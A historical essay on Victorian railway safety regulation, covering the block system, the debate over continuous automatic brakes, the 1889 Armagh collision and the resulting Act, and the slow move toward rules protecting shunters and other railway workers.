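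The same company had already had a warning. In January 1856 the wire of its distant signal at Hatfield froze inside a tube, and the signal showed clear for fifty minutes. An express then ran into a coal train. Wynne noted in his report to the Board of Trade that the wire had also frozen before Christmas, and he blamed whoever was responsible for maintaining it. In his annual report a year later, nineteen years before Abbots Ripton, Galton mentioned that many people favoured keeping signals normally at danger. He worried, as the London and North Western had, that drivers would come to expect the signal to clear.

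Collisions on lines with telegraph working had other causes too. Galton counted three in 1856. In one, a clerk forgot a train, and in the other two the brakes were too weak to stop a train that had received a danger signal. At Lewisham in 1857 eleven people died after the signalman at the previous box recorded a "line clear" message that Lewisham had never sent. In Welwyn Tunnel in 1866 two signalmen misunderstood each other about whether a train had come out, much as Killick and Brown had done.

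Even with these failures, the case for the block system over the time interval still holds. Galton himself wrote that collisions had been much less frequent with it. But the failures limit what a mandate could have achieved. By Lord Buckhurst's figures, 25 of the 61 collisions between following trains were unrelated to poor intervals of space. A law that fixed every detail of the Great Northern's signalling in 1870 might also have locked in the habit of leaving signals at clear. Opponents of compulsion raised a similar objection the year after Abbots Ripton.

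### Undivided responsibility

The government appointed a Royal Commission on Railway Accidents in 1874. It asked about 40,000 questions and reported in 1877. Viscount Bury, who moved a resolution on the report in the Lords on 27 April, complained that it contradicted itself, because it called parliamentary interference in the details of railway management highly injudicious and then made twelve recommendations for such interference. Only four commissioners signed the report without comment. One refused to sign, and another signed but disputed nearly every point in a report of his own.

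Bury wanted the Lords to affirm the "undivided responsibility" of the companies. His speech, in Hansard, contains six premises, here put in logical order.

1. Safety depends on the details of working, and railway managers understand these best. Government officials would have to learn from the managers and could only repeat what they said.
2. Companies already pay for their failures, because Lord Campbell's Act lets the families of people killed through negligence sue.
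3. If the state orders a precaution, it takes on part of the responsibility for the result, and the company feels less of it.
4. A compulsory appliance stops companies from improving on it.
5. A Board that could give orders about details would have to give more and more of them, until the state was running the railways.
6. Railway travel is already very safe. Train accidents had killed 155 passengers in about 1,863 million journeys from 1872 to 1875, or one in twelve million. The main remaining cause was human fallibility, which no law could cure.

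He concluded that direct interference by Parliament would tend to make railways more dangerous. The companies argued this too, and Galton had made much of the same case from inside the Board in 1857, when he wrote that a fixed legal standard would hold back improvement and relieve managers of responsibility without placing it on anybody else.

Galton's figures, however, weaken the sixth premise. The negligence of junior staff was the sole cause of only six of the 71 accidents that the inspectors reported on in 1856. Galton attributed most accidents to things that managers could control but did not remedy, through "negligence or false economy". The Earl of Aberdeen, one of the commissioners, told the Lords, according to Hansard, that when a man gives a wrong signal, an inspector may still find that some contrivance would have prevented the accident. Tyler had found this at Clayton.

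The second premise depends on how much the companies paid in compensation. Milner Gibson put the total for 1863 at about £170,000. At Rapier's £250 a mile, interlocking and block instruments for the 9,500 miles open at the end of 1858 would have cost about £2.4 million, or fourteen years of compensation at the 1863 rate, excluding wages for any extra signalmen. Collisions had other costs, and one director told the Commons in 1861 that a single accident could cost between £10,000 and £60,000. Even so, a director on a quiet line could reasonably have thought it cheaper to take the risk.

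Juries did not always make negligent companies pay, either. According to Hansard, the barrister and MP Edwin James described in the same debate a case in which the inspectors had found scandalous negligence because a train had too little brake power at its rear. The company's engineers testified that none was needed there, and the company won. A few days later it ordered brake power at the end of every train.

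Lord Cottesloe moved an amendment that accepted the companies' responsibility but still called for a law. It would have required only improvements "the value of which has been thoroughly ascertained", which is nearly the definition of a known fix. He observed that the state already sent inspectors into mines and factories and had recently begun to regulate shipping. This answers the first premise, since an inspector can check that a railway has the block system without knowing how to run the railway. It also partly answers the fourth, although Abbots Ripton shows that even a well-tried measure may need to change. Aberdeen added that the commissioners had deliberately named no particular device, to leave inventors free.

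The fifth premise is hard to reconcile with the Board's own history, since the Board had been imposing detailed requirements on new lines since the 1840s without coming any closer to running them. Near the end of his speech, Bury himself suggested a mandate with exemptions. Parliament could put the necessary requirements into a bill and let the Board waive them where appropriate, rather than give the Board new powers.

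The third premise had the most surprising supporter, Tyler, who had complained of recommending the block system in vain. According to Bury, Tyler had told the Commission that a tribunal with power over the companies would relieve them of responsibility and discourage invention. Tyler also thought it very unwise to make the Board choose between rival brakes, and believed that annual reports would keep the better companies improving. Bury was quoting selectively in support of his own motion, and the passages concern brakes and an appeal tribunal rather than the block system, on which expert opinion was much more settled. Still, Tyler evidently saw a drawback in compulsion even after companies had disregarded his advice for twenty years.

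Disraeli, then Prime Minister and Earl of Beaconsfield, opposed both Bury's and Cottesloe's motions in the Lords. He thought companies paid as much attention to the Board's suggestions as if they had legal force. He also warned that it would be unfair to order companies to enlarge their stations without giving them powers to buy land and raise capital. On punctuality, he mentioned a recent disaster in which a driver had lost time in a snowstorm and sped up to recover it. If he meant Abbots Ripton, he left out the frozen signals. He asked for more time to digest the Commission's evidence, and Bury and Cottesloe withdrew their motions. The Commission's brake trials had a longer influence, but Parliament did not compel companies to adopt the block system or interlocking until 1889, after the collision at Armagh.

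## Continuous brakes and the Armagh collision of 1889

A signal at danger prevents a collision only if the driver can stop in time. In September 1858 the Board of Trade warned the companies in a circular that most trains had too little brake power to prevent accidents. According to Hansard, Mr Baxter, the MP for Montrose, reminded the Commons of this in 1879 and complained that the Board had been urging the companies to act for twenty years. Parliament gave the Board power to order better brakes ten years later, 79 days after a collision at Armagh, in the north of Ireland, killed more people than any other railway accident in the United Kingdom in the nineteenth century.

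### Why a divided train runs away

In the early 1870s most trains still relied on hand brakes. The engine crew had a brake on the tender, and guards in one or more vans turned handles that pressed blocks against the van wheels. Most carriages had no brake. To stop the train, the driver whistled for the guards to start turning their handles. Arthur Peel, an MP who had served at the Board of Trade, gave the Commons an example from 1877. Workmen on the London and North Western had taken up 30 yards of track. The driver of an approaching train, travelling at 40 miles an hour, had 1,500 yards' notice but still ran into the gap at six miles an hour. Afterwards some of the wheel tyres were hot, some lukewarm and some cold, because four men had put on their brakes at four different times.

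A continuous brake lets the driver control all the brake blocks through a pipe that runs the length of the train. In the simple vacuum brake, an ejector on the engine sucks air out of the pipe, and the pressure of the outside air then forces the blocks against the wheels. The brake works only while the pipe is intact and connected to the engine. If the train breaks in two, air rushes into the pipe and the brakes come off, leaving the rear carriages without an engine or working continuous brakes.

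The automatic brake reverses the arrangement. In the automatic vacuum brake, according to ekeving.se, the ejector draws air out of the pipe and cylinders to hold the brakes off, and letting air in applies them. The driver or guard can let air in deliberately, and a parted coupling lets it in automatically, applying the brakes in both halves of the train. George Westinghouse, an American inventor, used compressed air instead. According to Railway Wonders of the World, he invented his air brake in 1869 and made it automatic in 1872. In the automatic version, each vehicle carries its own compressed air, and a fall in pipe pressure sends that air into the brake cylinder.

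Any fault in an automatic brake therefore tends to stop the train, whereas a fault in a simple vacuum brake leaves it without brakes. Railway managers disliked the automatic brake's failures because they were visible and delayed traffic. Mr Hick, a director of the London and North Western, told the Commons in 1879 that he distrusted all automatic machinery and preferred equipment that needed a skilful man to watch it.

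### The Newark trials

The Royal Commission on Railway Accidents asked drivers and guards how far their trains ran before stopping. Mr Harrison, a commissioner and engineer to the North Eastern Railway, later wrote that their answers were mere guesses. The Commission therefore arranged trials near Newark in 1875. *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter from an 1879 American book on railway accidents, describes the trials. Two engineers supervised, with help from officers and men of the Royal Engineers. Eight brakes competed, each on its own train of a locomotive and thirteen carriages, and the trains made about seventy runs over six working days. Railway Wonders of the World counts nine trains. Three of the brakes were American, namely Westinghouse's automatic, Westinghouse's vacuum and Smith's vacuum. The British entries used steam, air or pressurised water, and one was a simple emergency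 brake.

In the first runs, the trains used only hand brakes and took 1,120 yards to stop from an average speed of 47 miles an hour. Harrison wrote that ordinary expresses took 800 to 1,200 yards to stop, from speeds well below those of the fastest trains, and that railway officials had not expected this.

The Westinghouse automatic brake did best, and the Commission based its standard for an emergency stop on the results. On level track a train should stop in 275 yards from 50 miles an hour. A train's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, so for other speeds v the distance in yards is

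d = 275 × (v / 50)²

| Speed (miles an hour) | Stopping distance in the Commission's table (yards) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100 |
| 40 | 180 |
| 50 | 275 |
| 60 | 400 |

At 47 miles an hour the formula gives a stopping distance of 243 yards, and the trains with hand brakes had needed more than four and a half times that distance. The standard implies that a train slows by about 1 metre per second every second, compared with about 0.2 with hand brakes.

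The Commission asked Parliament for something looser, a legal duty to fit enough brake power to stop any train within 500 yards in all circumstances. Harrison explained that this allowed for bad weather, slippery rails and steep gradients. He also pointed out that at 60 miles an hour, each second's delay in getting the brakes fully on added about 30 yards to the stopping distance.

The stopping distances were strong evidence for continuous brakes, but weaker evidence that the brakes had to be automatic, because a good non-automatic brake could also stop an unbroken train. The argument for automatic brakes came mainly from the inspectors' accident reports. Captain Tyler wrote in 1874 that the brake should be "available in each part" if a train suddenly divided, and the Commission later quoted him.

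### The circular of 30 August 1877

The companies did not agree on a brake after Newark. According to *The Battle of the Brakes*, each company was fitting whatever its own officers had invented or had a stake in. When carriages with different brakes ran together in one train, the crew had to use hand brakes. The North Eastern ran further trials in May and June 1877, comparing the Westinghouse automatic brake with Smith's vacuum brake. Stops from 50 miles an hour averaged 15 seconds and about 220 yards.

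On 30 August the Board sent all the companies a circular. It complained that they had not taken even the first step of agreeing what a good brake must do, and it set five conditions:

- The brake must stop trains efficiently and act instantaneously, and drivers and guards must be able to apply it without difficulty.
- In an accident it must act instantaneously by itself.
- The crew must be able to put it on and take it off easily on the engine and every vehicle.
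- The company must use it regularly in daily working.
- Its materials must be durable and easy to maintain.

The Board added that companies that did not exert themselves would "call down upon themselves an interference" that it wanted to avoid as much as they did.

Few brakes on the market met all five conditions. *The Battle of the Brakes*, which strongly favoured Westinghouse, counted only his automatic brake and at most one other. By the same account, Smith's vacuum brake failed three of the conditions, since it was neither automatic nor instantaneous and its materials wore out. But it was simple and looked cheap, and about twice as many trains used it as used Westinghouse's.

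The London and North Western had its own brake, which its locomotive superintendent, Mr Webb, had helped invent. In 1877 the Board told the company that "a heavy personal responsibility" would fall on those answerable if this brake failed in an accident that a better one might have prevented. The company kept fitting it, and by June 1879 had it on 2,052 carriages. Its chairman, Mr Moon, reportedly told the shareholders that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake.

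There were financial interests on the other side too. After Tyler retired as chief inspector, Westinghouse invited him to join the brake company. Tyler disclosed the offer when he read a paper on brakes to the Society of Arts, and one listener called the paper an "elaborate puff". The offer is a reason to discount what he said about rival makers after leaving the Board, but not his 1874 recommendation, which he made while still its officer, or the measurements at Newark. Harrison, whose own company had tested both of the leading brakes, also endorsed the Board's conditions.

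### Returns instead of compulsion

In January 1878 ministers told both Houses that they were waiting for the companies' reply to the circular, which they hoped would make a law unnecessary (the Lords exchange is in Hansard). That June, Parliament passed an Act that required each company only to report on its continuous brakes every half-year. In December, according to Hansard, a junior minister admitted that most of the carriages equipped that year had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions, and said he had no reason to believe that the companies were "taking active measures" to meet them.

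Baxter pressed for compulsion in the 1879 Commons debate, saying that officials had investigated 1,234 accidents from 1870 to 1876 and thought that efficient brakes might have prevented or lessened 952 of them (77 per cent). "Prevented or lessened" is a generous category, and Hick thought weak brakes explained far fewer accidents. But Viscount Sandon, the President of the Board, accepted the inspectors' estimate of about three-quarters as "a great fact".

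The railway directors in the House gave several reasons for waiting. Colonel Makins estimated that fitting brakes on his own line would cost £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep. His company had ordered an automatic brake but could not get the makers to deliver it. He thought the patent holders would double their prices if Parliament made brakes compulsory. Mr Tennant recalled that an Act of 1868 had required a means of communication between passengers and train crew. The Board had approved one design and then withdrawn its approval, which left the law without practical effect.

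Continuous brakes were expensive but affordable. Peel had read that fitting them would cost £100 per engine and £35 per carriage. For the 4,833 engines and 40,651 carriages the companies were using by early 1880, that comes to about £1.9 million, spread over many companies and several years.

Sandon was willing to press the companies but not to compel them. He shared the view that they should bear undivided responsibility, and feared that any legal minimum would soon become the most a company would do, so that if Parliament required a stop within 500 yards, nobody would try for 100. He preferred publicity, and cited the block system as proof that it worked. At the ten principal companies, the share of the line under the absolute block ranged from 16 to 77 per cent in 1873, when annual returns began, and from 67 to 94 per cent at the end of 1878. The figures do not show how fast the companies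 would have moved without the returns. Bentinck, who had been pressing for legislation for two decades, replied that Sandon's approach was shutting the door after the horse was stolen.

Talk of legislation may even have slowed the adoption of continuous brakes. Baxter had heard that companies expected the government to act and were waiting for it to settle which brake to use. Waiting made sense for any single company, since Parliament might soon condemn whatever equipment it bought, and carriages that ran over several companies' lines needed compatible brakes. Some companies fitted two or three different brakes to the same vehicle.

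The half-yearly returns show slow progress at first. By March 1880, according to Hansard, the companies had fitted some kind of continuous brake to 28 per cent of carriages. They had equipped 2,912 carriages in 1879, and at that rate the rest would have taken another ten years. In August 1881 only seven of ninety companies had adopted a brake that met the conditions, according to Hansard. Progress then sped up. In May 1888 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, by then President of the Board, compared 1880 with 1887, and his figures are in Hansard's *Board of Trade working of railways*.

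| Compliance with the 1877 circular | Engines, 1880 | Engines, 1887 | Carriages, 1880 | Carriages, 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12% | 54% | 7% | 59% |
| Partial | 15% | 39% | 29% | 31% |
| None | 73% | 7% | 64% | 10% |

A carriage in the middle row might have a brake that worked well until the train came apart.

### The accidents in between

Inspectors repeatedly pointed out the lack of automatic brakes. In 1878 General Hutchinson reported on a collision between two halves of a divided train on the Great Northern of Ireland, and told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company replied that it was only trying out its simple vacuum brake and had not made a final choice, but it was still using that brake in 1889.

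In July 1884 a train on the Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway came apart near Penistone, in Yorkshire. The simple vacuum brake did not slow the carriages, and 24 people died. In September 1886 the same company's brake was to blame for a runaway at Penistone that injured 23 people. Hutchinson wrote that it was "very unsatisfactory" that the company had done nothing about automatic brakes since the first accident. A year later one of its trains ran into a standing Midland train at Hexthorpe, near Doncaster. The couplings broke on the first impact, which released the brakes, and about 200 tons of train ran on into the carriages ahead. This second impact caused the worst injuries.

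Hexthorpe also damaged the case for relying on returns. The company had reported that it worked the line on the absolute block system, but for years it had suspended the system there during the Doncaster races, the busiest time of the year, and put men with flags along the track instead.

Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, drew on these accidents when he campaigned for a law. His 1886 bill would have given the Board power to enforce its recommendations. Joseph Chamberlain, an earlier President of the Board, had proposed something similar in 1884. Hansard's *Bill 97 second reading* records Channing's argument that compensation was too small to change the companies' behaviour, at less than 1 per cent of their working costs. He also said that signalmen and drivers stood trial after accidents, but no director ever had.

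When Channing raised the subject again in May 1888, Hicks Beach promised to legislate on some points as soon as he could. By June he had no hope of doing it that session. In March 1889, according to Hansard, he told Channing that "other subjects must have precedence".

### The collision at Armagh

On the morning of 12 June 1889, a Great Northern of Ireland excursion train stood at Armagh, ready to take about 940 people, many of them Sunday school children, to the seaside at Warrenpoint. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, which contains Hutchinson's report and the evidence of witnesses, gives a detailed account of the collision that followed.

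The line out of Armagh climbs for about three miles, mostly at 1 in 75. The driver, McGrath, had never driven on it. His orders were to take thirteen vehicles, but he found fifteen. When he objected, the station master replied that other drivers did not grumble about excursions. Mr Elliott, the chief clerk to the traffic manager, was in charge of the train. He arranged for the engine of the next ordinary train to help push the excursion up the hill, then cancelled this when McGrath decided he could manage alone. The train left at about 10.15 and stalled twenty minutes later, about 200 yards short of the summit.

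Elliott decided to divide the train. The engine would take the first five vehicles to the next station, Hamilton's Bawn, and come back for the other ten. The train had simple vacuum brakes, so uncoupling the pipe released them on the rear carriages. After that, only the hand brake in the van at the back and some stones under the wheels held the ten vehicles on the slope.

To get started, McGrath let his engine roll back a foot or so, and it bumped the detached carriages. The stone under the front carriage gave way, and nine vehicles rolled down against the van and pushed it over the stones behind its wheels. The guard, Henry, was outside putting down more stones on Elliott's instructions. He climbed back in and tried with two passengers to tighten the brake, but the carriages were already moving. Staff had locked many of the doors, so few people could get out while the carriages were still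 moving slowly.

The carriages ran back a mile and a half. With no friction at all, they would have reached

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the height lost, here about 106 feet. That gives 56 miles an hour. Hutchinson allowed for resistance and estimated 40.

The ordinary train had left Armagh in the meantime. Under the staff and ticket system the company used on this single line, a driver had to carry a staff or a ticket for the section. This kept two trains from setting out towards each other, but a second train could follow the first after an interval. The fireman of the ordinary train saw the runaway about 500 yards off, and the crew had slowed their train from about 25 to 5 miles an hour when the runaway struck it. The collision, on an embankment 46 feet high, destroyed the last three vehicles of the excursion. Hutchinson counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged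 fifteen or under, and 260 injured. The final death toll was 80.

The ordinary train also split in two, and because its vacuum brake was not automatic either, both parts began rolling back towards Armagh. The driver and guard, though shaken, stopped them with hand brakes.

Hutchinson re-enacted the events with a similar train. The same engine, with an experienced driver, took it to the top at a steady 15 miles an hour. The hand brake in the rear van held ten vehicles on the slope, even when the front portion bumped them and there were no stones behind the van's wheels. He concluded that on the day of the accident either Henry had not applied the brake properly or a passenger in his crowded compartment had turned the handle. He held Elliott most responsible, for calling the guard out of the van and for ignoring the company's rules on stopped trains. Hutchinson estimated that the excursion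 would have reached Hamilton's Bawn at about 10.55 whether Elliott divided it or waited for the ordinary train to push it, so dividing it would have saved no time.

Human mistakes caused the Armagh collision, and the company's equipment could have been enough if people had used it well. Hutchinson still wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented it. Once Elliott's men had parted the pipe, the ten carriages would have braked automatically, whatever the guard, the passengers or the driver did next. A law requiring such brakes could have made these errors harmless, even if, as Viscount Bury had told the Lords in 1877, no law could cure human fallibility.

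Hutchinson was more cautious about the block system, which he thought would have made the collision much less severe. The ordinary train would have been waiting at Armagh, and the runaway would have lost speed on the gentler gradient and the level track before the station. If the points had been set as usual, the runaway would have turned into the goods yard. The line had opened in August 1864, when the inspectors did not yet require the block system on new lines.

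Elliott's prosecution for manslaughter went much as Channing had described. The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted him in October.

### Seventy-nine days

On 18 June, six days after the collision, Hicks Beach told the Commons that he could not yet say whether an automatic brake would have made a difference. He said he would consider a bill that session if Hutchinson reported that it would have. The government had just promised to bring in no new controversial business, and he hoped such a bill would not count as controversial.

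The exchange in Hansard shows how uneven the equipment was. In England 18 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the 1877 conditions. In Scotland 40 per cent had no continuous brake. The four principal Irish lines had automatic brakes on one engine and six vehicles between them. (The English share with no brake is higher than the 1887 figure for the whole kingdom, so the two counts probably covered different kinds of vehicle.) Hansard also records that in July the minister confirmed that the Great Northern of Ireland used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles and had no engine or carriage with a compliant brake.

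Hutchinson signed his report on 8 July, and a week later Hicks Beach introduced a bill. It covered the block system, the replacement of some level crossings with bridges and, most contentiously, safer couplings for goods wagons. When he moved the second reading on 23 July, he offered to drop the coupling clauses, but Hansard records that one member called out "I object", and the House postponed the bill. So late in the session, a single objector could hold up a bill that had no reserved time. Two days later W. H. Smith, the First Lord of the Treasury, told MPs who asked him to reserve time for the bill that it "must take its chance", according to Hansard. On 29 July another member objected, on the grounds that the bill would not be worth having without the coupling clauses. Hicks Beach withdrew it and introduced a shorter one the next day.

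That bill had its second reading on 2 August, as Hansard records. Hicks Beach quoted Hutchinson's findings, although the Board was withholding the report because of the criminal charges and did not send the company printed copies until November. He also cited accidents from 1888, including one in which a non-automatic brake failed when its pipe came loose. John Brunner, a Liberal MP, repeated the old argument that railway managers knew best about appliances, but did not force a vote. At one point someone had the House counted to check that forty members were present.

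The Lords gave the bill its second reading on 22 August, and it received royal assent on 30 August, twelve years to the day after the Board issued its circular.

### What the Board could now order

Section 1 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board order a company to adopt, within a set time, the block system, interlocked points and signals, and continuous brakes on all its passenger trains. The Act did not itself impose these measures. The Board could allow exceptions. It had to consider the nature and extent of the traffic, and to hear any company it thought entitled to be heard.

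The Act's brake requirements were the circular's five conditions with small changes. The circular had asked for a brake that acted by itself "in case of accident", and Tennant objected in 1879 that an axle could break without affecting the brake at all. The Act dealt with this by requiring the brake to apply itself if its own continuity failed, as happens when a train divides. Parliament did not name a maker, and Lord Balfour told the Lords, according to Hansard, that several brakes already in regular use met all the conditions and that any of them would do. This answered much of the old complaint that a law would freeze invention.

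A company that failed to comply with an order could face proceedings before the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal for railway disputes. To make compliance easier to pay for, section 3 let a company borrow by issuing debentures (secured loans) that ranked equally with or ahead of its existing ones. The Earl of Morley pointed out that this weakened existing lenders' claim to repayment. He supposed that only very poor and small railways would use the provision, and he did not oppose it.

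According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons in August 1890, nearly a year after the Act, that the Board had issued several orders but had held back those for many of the principal companies. The difficulty was mixed trains, which carried passengers along with goods wagons that had no continuous brake. The inspectors were working out exceptions with a committee of railway managers. He said most companies were preparing to comply in the meantime.

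The Great Northern of Ireland received its order on 20 November 1890, with eighteen months to complete the block system, interlocking and brakes. Hansard records that the Board let the company raise £60,220 for this work, about £111 per mile of its line. The deadline was therefore May 1892, almost three years after Armagh and about fourteen after Hutchinson had first told the company to fit automatic brakes.

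| Automatic continuous brake | Year | Years until the 1889 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse's automatic version | 1872 | 17 |
| Inspector's recommendation that each part of a divided train have a working brake | 1874 | 15 |
| Board's circular with five conditions | 1877 | 12 |
| General use | 1892 at the earliest | not applicable |

The delay is thirty-one years if counted from the 1858 circular, but at that time the Board was asking only for more brake power, and the automatic brake did not yet exist.

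### How much was left to compel

By 1889 the companies had done most of the work on signalling. According to Hicks Beach's figures, 93 per cent of double line was under the absolute block in 1887, up from 49 per cent in 1873, and 89 per cent of points and signals were interlocked, up from 39 per cent. Hexthorpe shows that the first figure somewhat overstated the progress. Mr M'Laren, the MP for Crewe, counted 4,400 places where the companies had still not met the inspectors' requirements for interlocking.

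More work remained on brakes, since about two in five carriages did not fully meet the conditions. If the companies had kept up their average pace from 1880 to 1887, about seven percentage points a year, they would have finished in about 1893. Since the Board's orders ran until at least 1892, the Act may have brought forward the fitting of the average carriage by only a year or so. Even the earlier pace was not purely voluntary, because the companies had worked under an open threat of legislation from 1877, with bills before Parliament in 1884 and 1886 and a minister's promise in 1888.

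The average does not show that some companies had barely begun. After twelve years of circulars, returns and published reports, the Great Northern of Ireland had not fitted a compliant brake to a single carriage.

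## Rules to protect railway workers

The 1889 Act was mainly a law for passengers. Railway workers died in much greater numbers, but usually one at a time, under a wagon or between two. In 1887, 422 railway workers died, more than five times the number of people killed at Armagh. Parliament passed the 1889 Act 79 days after Armagh, but took eleven more years to pass an Act for the workers. The Board of Trade then took another eleven years to make a rule on the first item in that Act's list.

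### Counting the deaths

| Year | Worker deaths | Passenger deaths in train accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1875 | 765 | 12 (collisions only) |
| 1887 | 422 | 25 |
| 1898 | 542 | 29 |
| 1904 | 410 | 6 |

These counts are not exactly comparable. The 1887 figures come from a newspaper summary of the Board's annual report, reprinted in *Shocking Rail Safety Report* (2024), and include contractors' men. The 1875 passenger figure, from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1913), covers only collisions involving passenger trains. The 1904 worker figure, from Hansard (1905), covers only deaths caused by moving trains and vehicles. The 1898 figure of 29 passengers covers only deaths that one MP blamed on the companies, according to Hansard. He blamed another 128 on the passengers' own carelessness. Adjusting for these differences would not close the large gap between worker and passenger deaths. The gap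 already existed in 1856, when 142 workers and 27 passengers died, according to the Board of Trade.

The early returns left out some of the workers who were killed. The Board's return for 1841, reprinted by The Peel Web, lists 28 dead company servants but notes that the count is incomplete, because the Board had not asked for accidents that were "not of a public nature". *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) explains that some companies made no returns at all under the 1840 Act, and that others seem to have thought it covered only passengers. The 1871 Act tried to include workers in the returns. But Hansard records that Mr Raikes, the MP for Chester, told the Commons shortly before the 1880 election that a man who died months after his injury was not counted among the dead.

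The companies also decided how to classify each death. For 1875 they attributed only 39 of the 765 deaths to causes beyond the worker's control. The workers disputed this in a petition that blamed long hours, short staffing and unenforced rules. An engine driver told the Royal Commission of 1874–77 that he had once worked 109 hours in six days. A goods guard told the commission that his traffic superintendent had called the rules "only a matter of form".

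Inspectors seldom investigated these deaths. According to Hansard's *Fatalities Among Railway Servants*, they investigated 8 of the 473 deaths caused by moving vehicles in 1894. The Board had just begun to employ two former railwaymen as sub-inspectors, and in 1897 90 of 501 deaths were investigated. With so few investigations, a common kind of fatal accident could go on for decades without leading to an official recommendation. When the sub-inspectors did make recommendations, the companies could ignore them. In a debate printed in Hansard's *Railways United Kingdom Inspection*, Mr Maddison, an MP who spoke for the railwaymen, said the sub-inspectors had reported eight badly lit shunting yards on the London and North Western, and the company had done nothing about five of them.

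The law gave the companies little financial reason to protect their workers better. A dead passenger's family could sue, but under the doctrine of common employment a worker generally had no claim against his employer for harm caused by a fellow worker. Raikes proposed fixed compensation of up to £200 for men who were not at fault. He estimated that, with 50 deaths and 500 injuries a year, this would cost the companies a combined £60,000 a year, about a third of what they had paid injured passengers in 1863.

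### Between the wagons

Most British goods wagons had a hook and a short chain in the middle of each end, with a buffer on either side. To join two wagons, a man had to lift the chain of one over the hook of the other. The hook was behind the line of the buffers, so he stepped between the wagons to reach it, often while an engine was pushing them together. If he was level with the buffers when the wagons met, they crushed him. Hansard (1900) records that a man died this way on 3 March 1900 at the Great Northern's goods station at Deansgate, Manchester. Four days later, at Ardwick in the same city, a porter trying to put down a defective wagon brake slipped, fell in front of the next wagon and died within hours.

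The cheapest remedy was a long pole with a hook on the end, which let the shunter (the man who sorted wagons into trains) lift the chain while standing beside the wagons. It needed no change to the wagons, but it did not work well enough to keep men from going between them.

Many wagons had a brake lever on one side only, so a man on the other side had to cross between or under the wagons to reach it. A second lever on the other side let him apply the brake without crossing.

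An automatic coupler locks by itself when two vehicles meet, so nobody has to stand between them to join them. To separate them safely, workers need a release they can operate from the side, which not every design had. Couplers also have to match each other, which mattered a great deal in Britain because collieries and other traders owned nearly half the wagons.

### The coupling clause of 1889

After Armagh, Sir Michael Hicks Beach gave up clauses that would have let the Board enforce an improved coupling system. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that he had met "very large and persistent opposition" to them.

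In the Hansard record of the debate on the replacement bill, Mr M'Laren said the lost clause was what had made the bill valuable to railway workers. He blamed "a few interested persons", meaning private wagon owners more than the railway companies. The wagon owners would have had to pay for new couplings, but most of the men at risk did not work for them.

M'Laren and Francis Channing also thought the minister had drafted the clause badly. M'Laren considered it too strict. Channing said his own earlier bill would have required only a certain standard of safety in couplings, and that a clause of that kind might have met the objections. M'Laren believed the government could still have passed a milder version if it had given the bill a good place in the timetable. The government preferred not to risk losing the rest of the bill at the end of a session.

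The companies did take one step themselves that year, resolving to refuse any wagon built after 1889 with dead buffers, which had no springs and made coupling more dangerous. Eleven years later Mr Renshaw, a Scottish MP with railway interests, told the Commons that the Caledonian Railway had added 9,221 dead-buffer wagons since the resolution and had not put a spring-buffered mineral wagon on its lines until 1894. He said that 3 per cent of the 20,000 or so traders' wagons on its system had spring buffers.

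### The American Act of 1893

Railway work was more dangerous in America than in Britain. In 1889 the President told Congress that American railway workers faced a peril "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which gave the railways five years to fit automatic couplers to all their rolling stock. It also required train brakes that the driver could work from the engine. Until then, brakesmen had walked along the roofs of moving freight cars to turn hand brakes.

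By the end of 1897 about 70 per cent of the rolling stock had automatic couplers. Maddison gave the Commons the casualty figures for coupling and uncoupling.

| | 1893 | 1897 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 433 | 214 | −51% |
| Injuries | 11,277 | 6,283 | −44% |

The United States was in a depression for much of this time, so there may have been less coupling to do. But the size of the fall is about what one would expect if the device worked. It helps only where both vehicles have it. If a share p of the vehicles have couplers and trains mix them at random, the share of joints that close automatically is

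p² = 0.7² = 0.49

Some cars already had couplers in 1893, which makes the match less neat than it looks.

The railways missed the original deadline, and the government gave them two more years, until 1900. Maddison later said that in the first year or two of the changeover, large numbers of men died when they found an automatic coupler on one car and a hand coupler on the next. American railways were still dangerous after the Act. According to Hansard (1914), 3,282 railwaymen died in the movement of traffic there in 1911–12, against 390 in the United Kingdom in 1911, though the American network was many times larger.

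### Why Britain did not follow

Charles Ritchie, President of the Board of Trade, sent the head of his railway department, Mr Hopwood, to see the American couplers in use. Hopwood reported that they had saved many lives. In February 1899 Ritchie introduced a bill modelled on the American law, as Hansard records. It would have let the Board require automatic couplings on all rolling stock after five years, and no company could then have hauled a wagon without them, whoever owned the wagon. After two years the Board could have required brake levers and destination labels on both sides of every wagon, and steam brakes on every engine.

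Within a month the bill was in trouble. According to Hansard's *The Railway Regulation Bill*, a deputation of private wagon owners met Ritchie, and one owner said the bill had given him many anxious nights. Ritchie replied that he would give up the couplings. Hansard also records that on 28 March he told the Commons that the demand for an inquiry meant the bill could not pass that session. One opponent mocked it as a "Bill for the discovery of an automatic coupling".

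That argument had some merit. Ritchie admitted that the one coupler MPs had seen on trial was unsuitable for British railways, and that his order could not take effect unless somebody found a better one within five years. American cars were longer and ran on gentler curves. James Bryce, a former President of the Board, thought the British companies should in that case adopt longer wagons, which would have made the change much more expensive.

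Private ownership was the harder problem, because the railway companies could not make the collieries convert their wagons. A three-man committee on wagon brakes counted about 750,000 company wagons and 650,000 private ones in 1906, according to a summary in GWR_Modeller's *BoT brake rules 1900s to late 1930s* (2021), an online discussion among railway modellers. If the companies had fitted automatic couplers to all their wagons and the traders to none, the companies would have paid to convert 54 per cent of wagons, but only 29 per cent of joints would have closed automatically, giving them less than a third of the benefit.

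The railway companies were also short of money. Esbester points out that Parliament had capped their charges from 1894 while their costs were rising. In the 1899 debate Mr Parker Smith, a Scottish MP, asked whether members who wanted expensive reforms would let the companies raise their rates to pay for them.

### The Royal Commission

Ritchie referred the question to a Royal Commission that included company directors, wagon owners and railwaymen. It took evidence for eighteen days and reported unanimously. The minister who moved the resulting bill in the Lords had sat on the Commission, and his figures for 1898 are in Hansard (1900).

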